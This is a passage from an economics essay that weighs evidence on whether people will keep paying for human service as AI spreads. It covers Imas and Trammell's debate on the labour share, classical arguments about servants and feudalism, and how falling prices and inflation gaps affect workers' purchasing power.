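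Imas draws on two sets of experiments that test the preference more directly, by keeping the product the same and changing only what buyers know about it. Imas and Madarász (2020), in *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion*, propose that people value something more when others want it and can't have it. Imas writes that people in their experiments would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a random group would have no chance to buy it. Buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and they couldn't infer anything about the product's quality from a random exclusion. Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* puts the premium lower, at 50% or more.

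Imas thinks the desire for exclusive things is hard to satisfy, because people can still compare themselves with others however much they own. But this desire doesn't necessarily help workers, since beach houses and machine-printed limited editions are exclusive too.

Imas and Graelin Mandel had participants bid for physical art prints, varying what they were told about how much AI had been involved and how many copies existed. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. In his later conversation with Patel, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference to the price of the AI print. The two accounts conflict, but in both the human-made print gains more from being unique. Imas thinks this is because people assume AI can always make another copy.

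Even so, exclusivity is a poor basis for mass employment, because a service stops being exclusive once most people have it. Exclusivity also doesn't add to the value of some services. A nurse's care, for example, isn't worth more to a patient when the next ward has no nurse.

Other researchers have tested whether people simply like human work better. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which participants see the same painting or hear the same music with different labels. People who believe a machine made it generally like it less, even when they say they can't tell human and machine work apart. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found the same for creative writing, and tried several ways to reduce the effect, none of which worked reliably. The penalty also applied when a human had written with AI's help. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found a similar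 bias against AI-assisted art. This could be a problem for Imas's future workers, since many of them will use AI for everything except the human part of their jobs.

People can give a low rating or answer a survey without spending any money, though. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. That preference often disappears when real money is involved. Stuff (2025) published an account by researchers who had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and offered it to more than 650 people. Participants said they preferred human writing, but most spent as much time and money on the story when it was labelled as written by AI. Stanford GSB reports that Goldberg and Lam concluded AI-generated images are substitutes for human-made ones.

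*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the most thorough test with real payments, using a small market in computer games. Participants started with a plain game, such as falling blocks, and improved it through three rounds of instructions to an AI that wrote the code. An AI also redesigned the same games on its own, with one attempt and no chance to test the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new version for at least a minute instead of the plain one. The rules made it in their interest to answer honestly. The three studies involved 1,025 people, including 180 who worked in games, graphic design or other creative jobs.

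In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. They would also pay more for the AI's games than for those by professionals, though the gap was smaller. Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, they would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that chance could easily explain. Telling some buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't raise their offers either. Before seeing the AI's ideas, the amateur designers expected its games to sell for 9 cents less than their own, and the professionals expected 17 cents less.

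This suggests that people will struggle to make a living by labelling products "human-made". It is weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, because a game takes a minute to play and the buyer never meets the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that a preference for human work might appear if buyers and producers knew each other, as they normally do in care and teaching. None of these experiments asked people to choose between a human therapist, carer or teacher and an AI that did the job equally well. Imas's case depends most on those jobs, and he told Patel that there are no data on which jobs are relational.

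### Why new inventions could shrink the share

Suppose people do prefer human service, and that the preference lasts. Philip Trammell still expects the labour share to fall towards zero. His essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), starts with a simple model that seems to favour Imas. A slightly rearranged form of it gives a person's satisfaction as

*u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))*

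Here *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and *L* the quantity of human service. *N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide, however many a person has, while human service can provide at most 1. If *N* is 10, people could live quite happily without any human service.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to how much people value one more unit. For machine goods that value is *e^(−K/N)*, which falls as people accumulate more of them. For human service it is *e^(−L)*, which stays the same because the number of workers per person doesn't grow. The table shows what share of spending goes to human service when *L* is 1. In the middle column nobody invents anything new, so *N* stays at 10, and in the last column inventions make *N* grow as fast as *K*.

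| Machine goods per person (*K*) | Share spent on human service, no new inventions | Share spent on human service, inventions keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

People's taste for human service is the same in both columns. Without inventions, they end up with so many machine goods that another one is nearly worthless to them, so they spend almost all their money on human service. Inventions keep giving them new machine goods to want, and the share they spend on human service shrinks to almost nothing.

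Trammell thinks history looks like the last column. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that people will one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want, while a song will always need a singer. They predict that singers will eventually receive nearly all of the country's spending. A thousand years later, the share spent on singers is still close to zero. People still enjoy songs, but they also spend money on later inventions such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Advanced AI would be able to invent such things much faster.

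Trammell's example from a single market is Coca-Cola. Americans consume several times as much soda per person as they did a century ago, and the company controls how much Coke it makes. Yet original Coke's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, because other firms kept inventing new drinks. Human workers have done better than Coke so far. In his Forethought essay, Trammell says this is mainly because nothing else could do what human minds and hands do, and he doubts that being human will be enough once machines can do the same work.

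The best modern evidence offered for this view comes from a study by Hubmer. He found that richer households buy more labour-intensive products, but that labour's share of American income fell as the country got richer. He attributes the fall to technology, which kept creating new uses for capital and outweighed the shift in demand. Hubmer worked with a fixed list of 362 goods, but Trammell argues that each of them is a changing collection in which newer, less labour-intensive versions replace older ones. A category such as "telephones" would contain very different products in 1980 and 2020.

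Trammell adds that human service takes up the customer's time. People who spend an evening at the theatre miss whatever entertainment AI has invented by then, so they might turn down a merely good play even if it were free. He makes the same point about taxis. Many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and if the robot car is better in every other way, they may turn down a free ride with a human driver. The argument works better for entertainment than for childcare, since a nanny gives parents more time, although a robot nanny would too.

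He also doesn't think that competition for status will preserve the labour share. Rich people can compete by owning beaches or historical artefacts, which are also scarce, or by having more wealth than their rivals. He expects wealth to accumulate over time among those who prefer to compete by investing.

Trammell doesn't claim to have proved any of this. He points out that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play it, and finds it hard to imagine that football will be different. His conclusion is also about labour's share of income, not the level of wages. He thinks wages could rise even as that share approaches zero, though he doesn't rule out that they could fall to zero too.

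### Are performers the right comparison?

Imas replied to Trammell in an exchange below his own essay. He accepts that AI will create new products, but denies that they will cancel out the move towards human service. His main objection is that singers are the wrong example, because human service also includes nursing, teaching and hospitality, which already make up a large part of the economy. He also thinks automating the paperwork in these jobs will make the human part more important to customers.

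Imas also rejects the comparison with the Middle Ages. A medieval lord who hired musicians had no recordings to choose instead. Today's rich can buy any machine-made product they like, and they still spend a lot on handmade clothes, personal chefs and live events. Imas thinks Hubmer's findings fit his own narrower claim, since richer people can demand more human work while technology reduces the labour share in other ways.

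Trammell conceded part of this. He wrote that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, the share of spending on relational goods may have risen a great deal over time and could keep rising. But he maintained that the spending of today's billionaires doesn't show how richer people will spend in the future, because billionaires can only choose between things that already exist. Middle-class people of the future might be richer than those billionaires and still spend less on human service, because they will have better machines to buy.

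Imas is right that a handful of performers can't represent all human service. But the growth of medicine and education doesn't prove that richer buyers will choose to pay for it, because during most of that growth no machine could diagnose an illness or teach algebra well. Patients who needed a doctor had to pay for a human one, whether or not they valued the human part. Hubmer's result is a more serious problem for the hopeful view, since the labour share fell even though richer people already favoured labour-intensive products. The result doesn't show that the share will fall to zero, however, and Imas's argument requires only that it stay above zero.

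### What would decide it

Imas told Patel he would collect data by offering people the same service in two forms, one fully automated and one in which a human does a single task, and measuring how much more they would pay for the version with the human. Varying the price would show how quickly customers switch to the machine when the human costs more. He said economists don't have good figures for how demand responds to price, and that the American government's database of job tasks is out of date and of poor quality.

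The test would be most useful for care, therapy and teaching, with an AI that gets results as good as a human's and customers who pay with their own money. It would also need to include people on ordinary incomes, because if only the rich would pay extra for a human tutor, there would be some tutoring jobs but not the broad demand that Imas describes. Repeating the test as AI improves would show whether the preference for humans lasts or is partly mistrust of a new technology.

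Even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave out Trammell's main concern, because nobody can say what they would pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. To test it, economists would need to follow household budgets for years in places where people can already choose a good machine, such as cities with driverless taxis. As households got richer and new products appeared, a steady or rising share of income spent on human service would support Imas, and a falling share would support Trammell. The falling share would count for Trammell even if the same households still told researchers that they preferred people.

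## The case that society splits into owners and servants

Even if people keep wanting human service, as Imas expects, the workers who provide it may be poor. A tutor can teach the children of a dozen ordinary families or live in the house of one very rich family. Pessimists expect AI to leave most of the spending power with a small group of owners, so everyone else would have to earn a living from them. Economists and philosophers worked out the main steps of this argument long before computers existed, but they disagreed about why rich people hire servants.

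### From retainers to diamond buckles

In 1776, Adam Smith described a medieval landowner whose estate produced far more food than his household could eat. Without foreign trade or fine manufactures, the landowner couldn't exchange the surplus for anything he wanted, so he used it to feed as many people as it could support, even a thousand. They had nothing to give him in return, so they obeyed him. Smith found a late example in the Scottish Highlands, where Cameron of Lochiel never had more than £500 a year in rent but led 800 of his own people into the rebellion of 1745. Lochiel also judged criminal cases among them without legal authority.

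Trade ended this arrangement because merchants offered the lords things they could enjoy alone. Smith wrote that the lords gave up the cost of keeping a thousand men for a year, and their power over those men, for "a pair of diamond buckles". They dismissed their retainers and granted tenants long leases in return for higher rents. In Smith's day, a man with £10,000 a year could spend it all without directly keeping twenty people. He might still support as many people as a medieval lord by buying what they made, but they didn't have to obey him, because a jeweller, for example, could have several hundred other customers.

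Smith's history weakens the pessimists' case, because owners in an AI economy will have far more to buy than a medieval lord did. If they prefer new machine-made products to human attention, as Trammell expects, they may keep few servants. But the jeweller was independent because making buckles took human work. If AI designs the buckles and robots make them, hardly anyone earns a wage from the sale, and the former jeweller has no customers and no lord to support him.

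### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo at first believed that machines lower prices for everyone and that displaced workers find other jobs. He withdrew this view in 1821 in a new chapter on machinery in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, writing that replacing people with machines is "often very injurious" to workers.

His example is a businessman with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and pays £13,000 in wages. His workers produce £15,000 of food and other necessities a year, which replaces the wage money and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, so the other half bring only £7,500 of necessities to market. He takes his usual £2,000 and has £5,500 left for wages.

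| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Value of necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Money left to pay wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |

Counting the machine, the businessman is as rich as before, so he has no reason to regret building it. But he can now pay less than half as much in wages. Ricardo had earlier assumed, wrongly, that when owners' income grows, a country's total output must grow too.

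Ricardo explained that his example assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, and that real machines arrive gradually. He also expected cheaper goods to help owners save and invest more, which would create jobs for some of the displaced workers. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody at home. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted that machines could lower general wages in only two cases. One is Ricardo's, where building the machine takes workers away from producing what workers consume. In the other, the machine uses up more of those goods than it produces. Ricardo's example of this second case was a farmer who gives the food of fifty men to horses. Noah Smith's worry that data centres could outbid people for energy also fits the second case.

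Ricardo thought the way owners spend their profits also matters to workers. Like Adam Smith, he imagined someone with £10,000 a year. If this person buys furniture and fine clothes, workers are employed to make them, but the spending creates no other jobs. If he buys food and plain clothing to support servants, about as many workers are employed to produce those goods, and the servants have jobs as well. Ricardo concluded that workers should want the rich to spend less on luxuries and more on servants. He listed greater demand for menial servants first among the benefits workers could get from successful machinery.

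His count leaves out the work created when furniture makers spend their own wages. A better reason for his conclusion is that a servant's wage goes entirely to a worker, while the price of a chair also covers machinery and profit. An owner who spends $100,000 on servants at $25,000 each employs four people. If wages make up 10% of the price of factory goods, spending the same sum on those goods supports less than half a job at that wage. The difference grows as factories automate. Ricardo's argument covers the number of jobs but not what they pay.

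Forty years later, England had many machines and many servants. In *Capital*, Karl Marx cited 1,208,648 servants in the 1861 census of England and Wales. That was nearly twice the 642,607 people in textile factories, and slightly more than textile workers and miners combined. Five new industries (gas, telegraphs, photography, steamships and railways) employed only 94,145 people in total.

Marx argued that machines had enlarged the servant class. Factories could produce necessities with fewer workers, so more of the country's output went to owners, who could afford to employ servants for their own comfort. Workers who had lost a trade were worth little to employers outside it and crowded into a few badly paid occupations. Marx expected the servant class to keep growing.

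One census can't show that factories created the demand for servants, though, and later figures don't fit the prediction well. In *Critique of Economic Reason*, the French philosopher André Gorz (1989) puts domestic and personal servants at 14% of Britain's working population between 1851 and 1911. That is a very large class, but the figure suggests that the number of servants grew only as fast as the workforce.

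### When it pays to buy someone's time

Gorz was answering an argument very like Andreessen's. Edmond Maire, a French trade union leader, expected that automation would make industrial goods cheaper and that people would spend the savings on new local services. Gorz replied that prices fall because firms pay fewer workers, so the benefit goes to people who still have good jobs. Only they can afford the new services, and the people who lost their jobs end up providing them.

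Gorz's reply assumes that displaced workers find nothing as good elsewhere, which wasn't true of most families who left farming for factories and offices. But he also explains when hiring help saves time, and that argument holds whatever happened to the worker before. Suppose I pay someone to do two hours of housework that I could do equally well in the same time. I gain free time only if I earn more in two hours than the worker does. Otherwise, I have to work at least as long to pay for the housework as I would have spent doing it. Gorz compares hiring help at equal pay to two mothers paying each other to look after their children.

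The table applies his condition to a cleaner who charges $20 an hour.

| Buyer's hourly take-home pay | Work needed to pay for two hours of cleaning | Free time gained |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2 hours | None |
| $40 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| $100 | 24 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| $400 | 6 minutes | 1 hour 54 minutes |

Tax makes the condition stricter. If a cleaner charges $20 an hour and the buyer also earns $20 but takes home $15, the buyer must work 2 hours and 40 minutes to pay for two hours of cleaning.

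Gorz's conclusion that personal services can expand only where inequality is growing is too strong. His arithmetic requires a pay gap, but not a growing one, and it applies only when the worker is no faster or better than the customer. Gorz excludes plumbers and hairdressers, who do things their customers can't, and canteens, which cook for many people at once. A nursery worker who looks after five children costs each family a fifth of a wage, so parents who earn no more than she does can pay for her, whereas a private nanny for one child costs a whole wage. Some people would also pay someone who earns as much as they do to do a job they hate. The need for a pay gap applies best to cleaners, drivers, errand-runners and nannies, and in those jobs a wider gap means that the better-off can buy more help.

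Gorz also distinguished servants from carers and teachers. A physiotherapist examines the patient and decides on the treatment. A shoeshiner does something customers could do themselves in less time than they spend sitting there, and Gorz thought they were really paying for the pleasure of being served. Both jobs could belong to Imas's relational sector, because customers want a person to do them, but only the physiotherapist has professional authority. The growth of nursing or teaching is therefore poor evidence that a servant class is returning. *What About the Workers?*, a socialist article from 1990, makes the related objection that there was little evidence that people who moved into service work always moved down in the world.

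Gorz also wrote about young people who delivered hot croissants and pizzas, and about companies that hired out servants for a few hours at a time on insecure terms. Granter and Aroles, in *Crisis and Utopia*, credit him with foreseeing much of what the gig economy later became. Gorz proposed shortening everyone's working hours as productivity rose, without cutting their income, so that more people could have a proper job and do their own housework.

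### Three claims in the word "feudal"

Writers who call this future feudal may mean that a few people own most of the wealth, that most work is personal service, or that workers depend politically on the people above them and have little chance of rising. Each could happen without the others. A country could have a handful of trillionaires and hardly any servants, or millions of servants who vote, change employers and send their children to university. The feudal split combines concentrated wealth with low-paid service but doesn't require political dependence.

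Brynjolfsson and Unger describe a scenario with both parts of the split, in which displaced workers become nannies and doormen. Branko Milanovic, an economist who studies inequality, describes four classes in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*. People nobody will employ are at the bottom, below service workers who earn low to moderate pay and could lose their jobs to AI at any time. People with high incomes from both work and capital are in the class above, and the "techno-lords" are at the top. Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities and class, argues in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026) that AI is giving a few technology companies more power than governments. In *Capital's Grave* (2025), the political theorist Jodi Dean sees a "neofeudal" economy developing in which owners collect rents and most other people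 work as servants.

| | Concentrated wealth | Personal service | Political dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorz | Not central; the buyers are mostly well-paid professionals | Yes | Personal dependence on the people served |
| Brynjolfsson and Unger | A small skilled elite, possibly with a few dominant firms | Yes | Not part of the scenario |
| Milanovic | Yes | In part; service jobs of many kinds | Expects unrest more than obedience |
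| Kotkin | Yes, in technology firms | In part; gig work alongside state aid | Yes |
| Dean | Yes, through rents | Yes | Yes, on platforms and private rules |

The economic argument is clearest for concentrated wealth. Brynjolfsson and Unger point out that computers have already replaced many middle-income jobs, and that AI can now do creative work that once seemed safe from automation. They also say that training a leading model is expensive (GPT-4 cost over $100 million), which favours the biggest firms. But they describe another possible future in which free models let small firms compete, and models such as Qwen3.5 have since made that more plausible. Brynjolfsson and Unger think the unequal future is the more likely one if governments and companies do nothing, but they don't treat it as inevitable.

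Milanovic expects owners' share of income to rise because the economy will use much more capital. The return on each dollar of capital need not rise, since AI is expensive to build and will make some older investments worthless. About 3% of Americans are already among both the top tenth of earners and the top tenth of capital owners, and Milanovic expects them to use their salaries to buy more shares in the most profitable companies. Adam Smith thought large fortunes rarely lasted in trading countries because rich families spent them on themselves, but a family that keeps reinvesting does not lose its fortune this way. Milanovic sketches his argument without giving estimates, and he accepts that inequality could rise less if people in the middle also gain capital income from AI.

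The evidence for a society of servants is weaker. Dean writes that most workers in rich countries have moved from producing things to serving, and that services provide 70–80% of employment there. That figure includes surgeons, programmers and insurance clerks, few of whom are servants in the ordinary sense. Dean also writes that when rich people stayed at home during the pandemic, millions of workers in restaurants, hotels and tourism lost their livelihoods. Many of those jobs depended on well-off customers, but governments had also closed the businesses, and ordinary customers stayed away.

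Dean's explanation of why service jobs survive is better than her count of them. Automation pushes people into the work that remains, such as changing a baby's nappy or lifting an old person out of bed. Some of this work remains because machines can't do it well, and some because wages are so low that employers don't bother to buy machines. Low pay could therefore protect service workers' jobs. Cheap robots would remove that protection, which is what the service workers Milanovic describes fear.

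There is also a limit to how many servants the rich could employ. If owners were 1% of adults and half of all adults lived by serving them, each owner would need the equivalent of 50 full-time staff. Smith's rich man kept fewer than 20. Owners could share staff through hotels, restaurants and private clinics, but a very small elite would still have to want an enormous amount of human attention. The split is easier to imagine with a larger class of buyers, such as the professionals in Gorz's account, but AI may take away the salaries they use to pay for help. In an earlier essay, written for UnHerd in 2023, Kotkin predicts that AI will push many professionals down. He cites a journalist who concluded from interviews with 147 founders of digital companies that most people would come to rely on gig work and government aid. That conclusion is based on what founders expect, and they have been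 wrong about jobs before. Widespread reliance on state aid would also be closer to an economy with little paid human work than to a feudal split.

Kotkin's main argument in 2026 is about political power. He compares technology companies and politicians to the English barons and King John, whom the barons forced to accept limits on royal power in 1215. As evidence, he says that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. If he means those countries' GDP, as such comparisons usually do, he is comparing the price of a company's expected future profits with one year of a country's income. Neither Apple nor Microsoft can tax or imprison anyone. Kotkin's point about influence is stronger. He links the light-touch supervision of AI that Donald Trump favours to what most of the companies want. But he also reports that chief executives go along with their employees'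 politics because they fear those employees, which doesn't fit a comparison with lords and serfs.

In Milanovic's version, the bottom class might not obey anyone. He thinks that if 15% or 20% of the workforce had no prospect of a job, the state would have to support them indefinitely, and they would have time to plot rebellions. A techno-lord might recruit them against a rival, much as Roman leaders did in the last years of the republic. This is speculation, but it differs from the Highlands of 1745, where Lochiel's men followed the person who fed them. People on state benefits depend on the government, so a techno-lord who wanted their obedience would first have to control the benefits or offer something better.

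### Servants with free contracts

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, thinks the word "feudal" hides how the modern economy works. His *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) separates two meanings of "feudalism". Marxists use it for a way of producing things in which peasants have their own tools and livestock and the lord takes part of what they produce, backed by law, custom and the threat of violence. A modern worker, by contrast, can refuse any job but must eventually accept one because she owns no other means of support. Most non-Marxist historians use "feudalism" for a political system in which people live under the private power of a lord and depend on him personally. The opposite of that system is citizenship, with public laws and rights that apply to everyone.

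On the economic definition, technology companies are still capitalist. Google produces a service people want, quick search of the world's information, and makes money by selling advertisers access to its users. A firm can also be capitalist without hiring anyone. Morozov (2023) gives the example of an automated car wash, which has no staff but still competes for customers by cutting its costs. He blames a "factory bias" among Marxists for the confusion over whether such firms are capitalist. He also argues that violence and dispossession have accompanied capitalism throughout its history, so finding them today doesn't show that it has ended. He allows that certain features of feudal society, such as private power over public matters, may be coming back.

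Dean rejects the idea that a contract makes the two sides free and equal. In a 2020 essay quoted in *Technofeudalism reviewed by Geert Lovink* (2024), she wrote that force and domination had grown so strong that this idea was no longer believable "even as a governing fiction". Her reply to Morozov in New Left Review, *Same as It Ever Was*, uses Uber drivers as its main example. They own their cars and choose their hours, but Uber sets the terms, controls what they know about each job and penalises those whose ratings fall. Many borrowed to buy the car and have to keep driving to pay off the loan. Dean argues that drivers depend on an algorithm that controls their access to customers, and on private rules, such as compulsory arbitration, that keep disputes out of public courts. She accepts that this differs from a medieval servant's dependence on a particular person.

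The Uber example supports Dean on political power better than on the economic system. A driver in debt may find it very hard to leave, but Uber can't send anyone to bring him back. In February 2021 a British court rejected Uber's claim that its drivers were independent contractors, so public law still applied to Uber, at least in that case. Dean also argues that Uber used investors' money to drive out competitors, but that describes a monopoly, which capitalist countries have had before and have sometimes broken up.

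Even if Morozov is right about the word, the pessimists could still be right about the future. The servants Marx counted in 1861 outnumbered factory workers, though most of them worked for wages and could legally leave. Free contracts don't prevent a society of owners and servants, but they do let a servant leave for a better offer. Her bargaining power therefore depends on how many employers want her and whether they compete. Smith's jeweller didn't depend on any one customer because he had hundreds. An Uber driver may have thousands of passengers but can reach them through only one or two apps, and a live-in nanny who quits loses her home as well as her wage.

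## When lower prices raise purchasing power

A servant's bargaining power affects her money income. Her purchasing power is that income divided by the price of what she buys, so if prices fall, she can take a pay cut and still live as well as before. The more of her budget she spends on things that get cheaper, the larger the cut she can absorb.

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and spends $500 on goods whose prices halve and $500 on things whose prices stay the same. Everything she used to buy now costs $750. If her pay stays the same, she can buy a third more than before. If it falls 25%, to $750, she can still buy what she bought before. If it falls 40%, to $600, she can buy only four-fifths as much.

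Her neighbour also earns $1,000, but spends $800 on rent and care for her mother, and only $200 on the goods. When the price of the goods halves, the same purchases cost her $100 less.

| | Worker (half her budget gets cheaper) | Neighbour (a fifth gets cheaper) |
|---|---|---|
| New cost of the old basket | $750 | $900 |
| Steady pay | Buys 33% more | Buys 11% more |
| 25% pay cut | Level | 17% worse off |
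| 40% pay cut | 20% worse off | 33% worse off |

The largest pay cut that still lets someone afford her old basket of goods is the share of her budget that gets cheaper multiplied by the percentage fall in price. That is 25% for the worker (50% of 50%) and 10% for the neighbour (20% of 50%). Andreessen's prediction that $100 goods will sell for a penny is therefore only partly reassuring. Even if the goods became free, the worker could not afford her old basket after a pay cut of more than 50%, nor could the neighbour after a cut of more than 20%.

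A fixed basket exaggerates the losses a little, because people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. If the worker always spends half her money on the goods, the 40% pay cut leaves her about 15% worse off instead of 20%. The neighbour's loss shrinks only from 33% to 31%. With a fixed basket, a 12.5% rise in the neighbour's rent and care costs would cancel her savings on the cheaper goods, even if her pay stayed the same. The Baumol effect pushes up the price of care as long as other employers compete for carers, and AI can't create more land in city centres. Falling prices don't reduce debts either, because a borrower still owes the same number of dollars.

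### Whose shopping gets cheaper

Poorer households tend to spend a larger share of their budgets on essentials. In *Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity*, Gindelsky and Martin (2025) combined American household surveys with the national accounts for 2000 to 2023. Housing, utilities, food and health care made up about 49% of spending by the poorest fifth and 35% by the richest fifth. These figures include what governments and employers pay for households' health care, so some of the gain from cheaper medicine would go to taxpayers instead of patients.

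Financial services and insurance made up 11% of spending by the richest fifth and 4.5% by the poorest fifth. Much of this work is paperwork and advice, which AI can increasingly do. If AI halved the price of these services, the richest fifth would pay 5.5% less for everything they buy, and the poorest fifth about 2.3% less.

The AI boom has made some goods more expensive. Computers usually get cheaper in the official price index because statisticians count it as a price cut when a more powerful machine sells for the same price. But Madison365's *AI is making your life more expensive. Here's how* reports that prices of computers and related products rose in the first half of 2026. Microsoft raised Xbox console prices by about 25% and blamed a components crisis.

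Before the AI boom, prices in America rose faster for the poor than for the rich. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2018) used barcode records of what about 50,000 households bought between 2004 and 2015. It found that prices of retail goods rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth. Across all household spending, the gap was 0.37 points a year.

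According to the official price index, the gap in real income between the top and bottom fifths grew by 15.6% from 2002 to 2019. Jaravel (2024), in *Distributional Consumer Price Indices*, gave each group its own index and found that the gap grew by 22.6%. Prices therefore rose about 6% more for the poorest fifth than for the richest over those 17 years. Rent, vehicles, air fares, cigarettes and electricity account for over 60% of the difference in inflation.

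Gindelsky and Martin found a much smaller difference. In their data, inflation averaged 2.28% a year for the poorest fifth and 2.21% for the richest. The poorest tenth had higher inflation than the richest tenth until 2012, and slightly lower inflation after that. The main reason is that financial services, which richer households use more, rose in price by 3.4% a year. But part of this spending is an estimate of banks' indirect charges, which Gindelsky and Martin assigned to households according to their assets. Jaravel's measure mostly follows what households pay directly, so it is a better guide to what a worker can buy with her wages.

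Neither of these indices accounts for prices rising at different rates within a category. If the cheapest bread goes up by 10% and expensive bread by 2%, both households appear to face the same rise in the price of bread. *Cheapflation Cycles* (2026) studied food purchases and found that, for this reason, official statistics understate the difference in inflation between poor and rich households by 70–90%. The gap widened sharply in the Great Recession and again between 2021 and 2023.

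Even Jaravel's 6% is small compared with a 25% or 40% pay cut. Changes in a worker's pay would therefore matter much more than which goods get cheaper, unless AI makes prices diverge much faster than they did before 2019.

### Firms go where the money is

Jaravel's explanation for the gap is a reason to expect it to widen. When rich people's incomes grow faster, demand grows faster for the things they buy. Firms then bring out new products for them, and the extra competition pushes down the prices of existing ones. For example, organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015, while sales of organic food grew by 11.2% a year. Cheaper organic food also held down the official food price index, which determines how much food stamps go up. People on food stamps therefore got smaller increases, although most of them didn't buy organic food.

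Falling prices can also attract buyers, so Jaravel needed changes in demand that prices hadn't caused. He used differences in population growth between age groups, ethnic groups and regions, which buy different things. When these differences made demand for a product grow one percentage point faster, its inflation was 0.42 points lower. At least half of this effect came from sellers accepting smaller markups. A big market that had stopped growing had no such effect. Jaravel estimates that differences in demand growth explain over half of the inflation gap in shop goods. His review of the wider research, *Inflation inequality*, concludes that foreign trade mostly hasn't caused similar gaps between Americans' inflation rates.

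If AI moves income from workers to owners, workers could therefore have less money, and firms could also put less effort into making cheaper and better versions of the goods workers buy. Jaravel's estimate implies that if demand for owners' goods grew five percentage points a year faster than demand for workers' goods, inflation would be about two percentage points lower for owners' goods. This is a rough guess because it applies a result from American shops to a much bigger change.

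*Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) makes a related argument about whole countries. A factory is expensive to set up, so it is worth building only if it can sell enough to cover that cost. Where foreign trade is costly, the buyers have to be local. Growth in farming or exports can give them the income to buy, but enough people have to share in it to create demand for a broad range of manufactured goods.

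For example, a carpenter might make tables for $100 each. A factory could make them for $50 each, plus $20,000 a year for the building and machines. At a price just under $100, it has to sell about 400 a year to break even. If 800 households buy a table each year, the factory can charge $75 and cover its costs. But if the same national income goes to 20 rich families who buy three tables each, the factory would have to charge about $383 per table, so nobody builds it and a table still costs $100. The rich families can spend the rest of their money on other handmade goods or on servants, as Adam Smith's landowner did.

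This argument is weaker for anything AI can deliver over the internet. A software company can sell worldwide, and each extra copy costs it almost nothing. AI may also lower the cost of designing a product, so that a firm can make money from fewer buyers. The free model Qwen3.5 reached poorer users even though they were not a rich market. But a clinic or a block of flats still needs local people who can pay, and housing and health care take up much of a poor household's budget.

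### If the customers have no wages

The factory example raises the possibility that AI could make so many people poor that firms have too few customers. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* works out when this would shrink the whole economy. Its first example is an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When self-operating nets replace the fishermen, the fishermen pick coconuts instead, and everyone gets cheaper fish. But when machines also pick the coconuts, the workers earn nothing and have nothing to spend. The owners still want only 200 items a day, so most of the machines' capacity of 10,000 is unused.

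In Imas's numerical example, households spend a baseline amount whatever their income, plus a fraction of each dollar they receive. That fraction, the marginal propensity to consume, is 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. Firms produce only what people buy and, in the simplest version, don't invest.

Before AI, workers get 60% of income. Of an average dollar, households therefore spend

0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62

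Baseline spending is 38. Output, *Y*, has to equal total spending, so *Y* = 38 + 0.62*Y*. This gives *Y* = 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100.

AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. The fraction spent falls to

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235

People already have most of what they want, so cheaper goods raise baseline spending only from 38 to 40. Output is now 40 ÷ 0.765 = 52.3, a fall of nearly 48%, although the economy could produce far more than before.

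Imas writes that the labour share would probably have to fall a long way before output shrank, but in his own example it wouldn't have to fall far. With baseline spending at 40, output falls below 100 as soon as the labour share drops below 57%. In the same equation, the result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall.

| Baseline spending after AI | Labour share below which output shrinks |
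|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | Output never shrinks |

Imas uses an example from the economist Luis Garicano to illustrate how people can have enough of something. The real price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody wants 40,000 times as much light. A reader replied that use per person had risen about 13,000-fold. If that is right, people kept finding uses for light long after they could light a room, but they spent about two-thirds less on it, which left them money for things that didn't exist in 1800.

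In the simplest version, owners save 80 cents of every extra dollar, and those savings have no further effect on the economy. This is a more serious weakness, because more saving normally lowers interest rates, which encourages firms to borrow and invest. Imas therefore adds investment, equal to 15% of output before AI. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50% of output to keep the economy at its old size. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that, firms expect weak sales and invest less, which weakens sales further. Output ends up at about 37, lower than in the version without investment.

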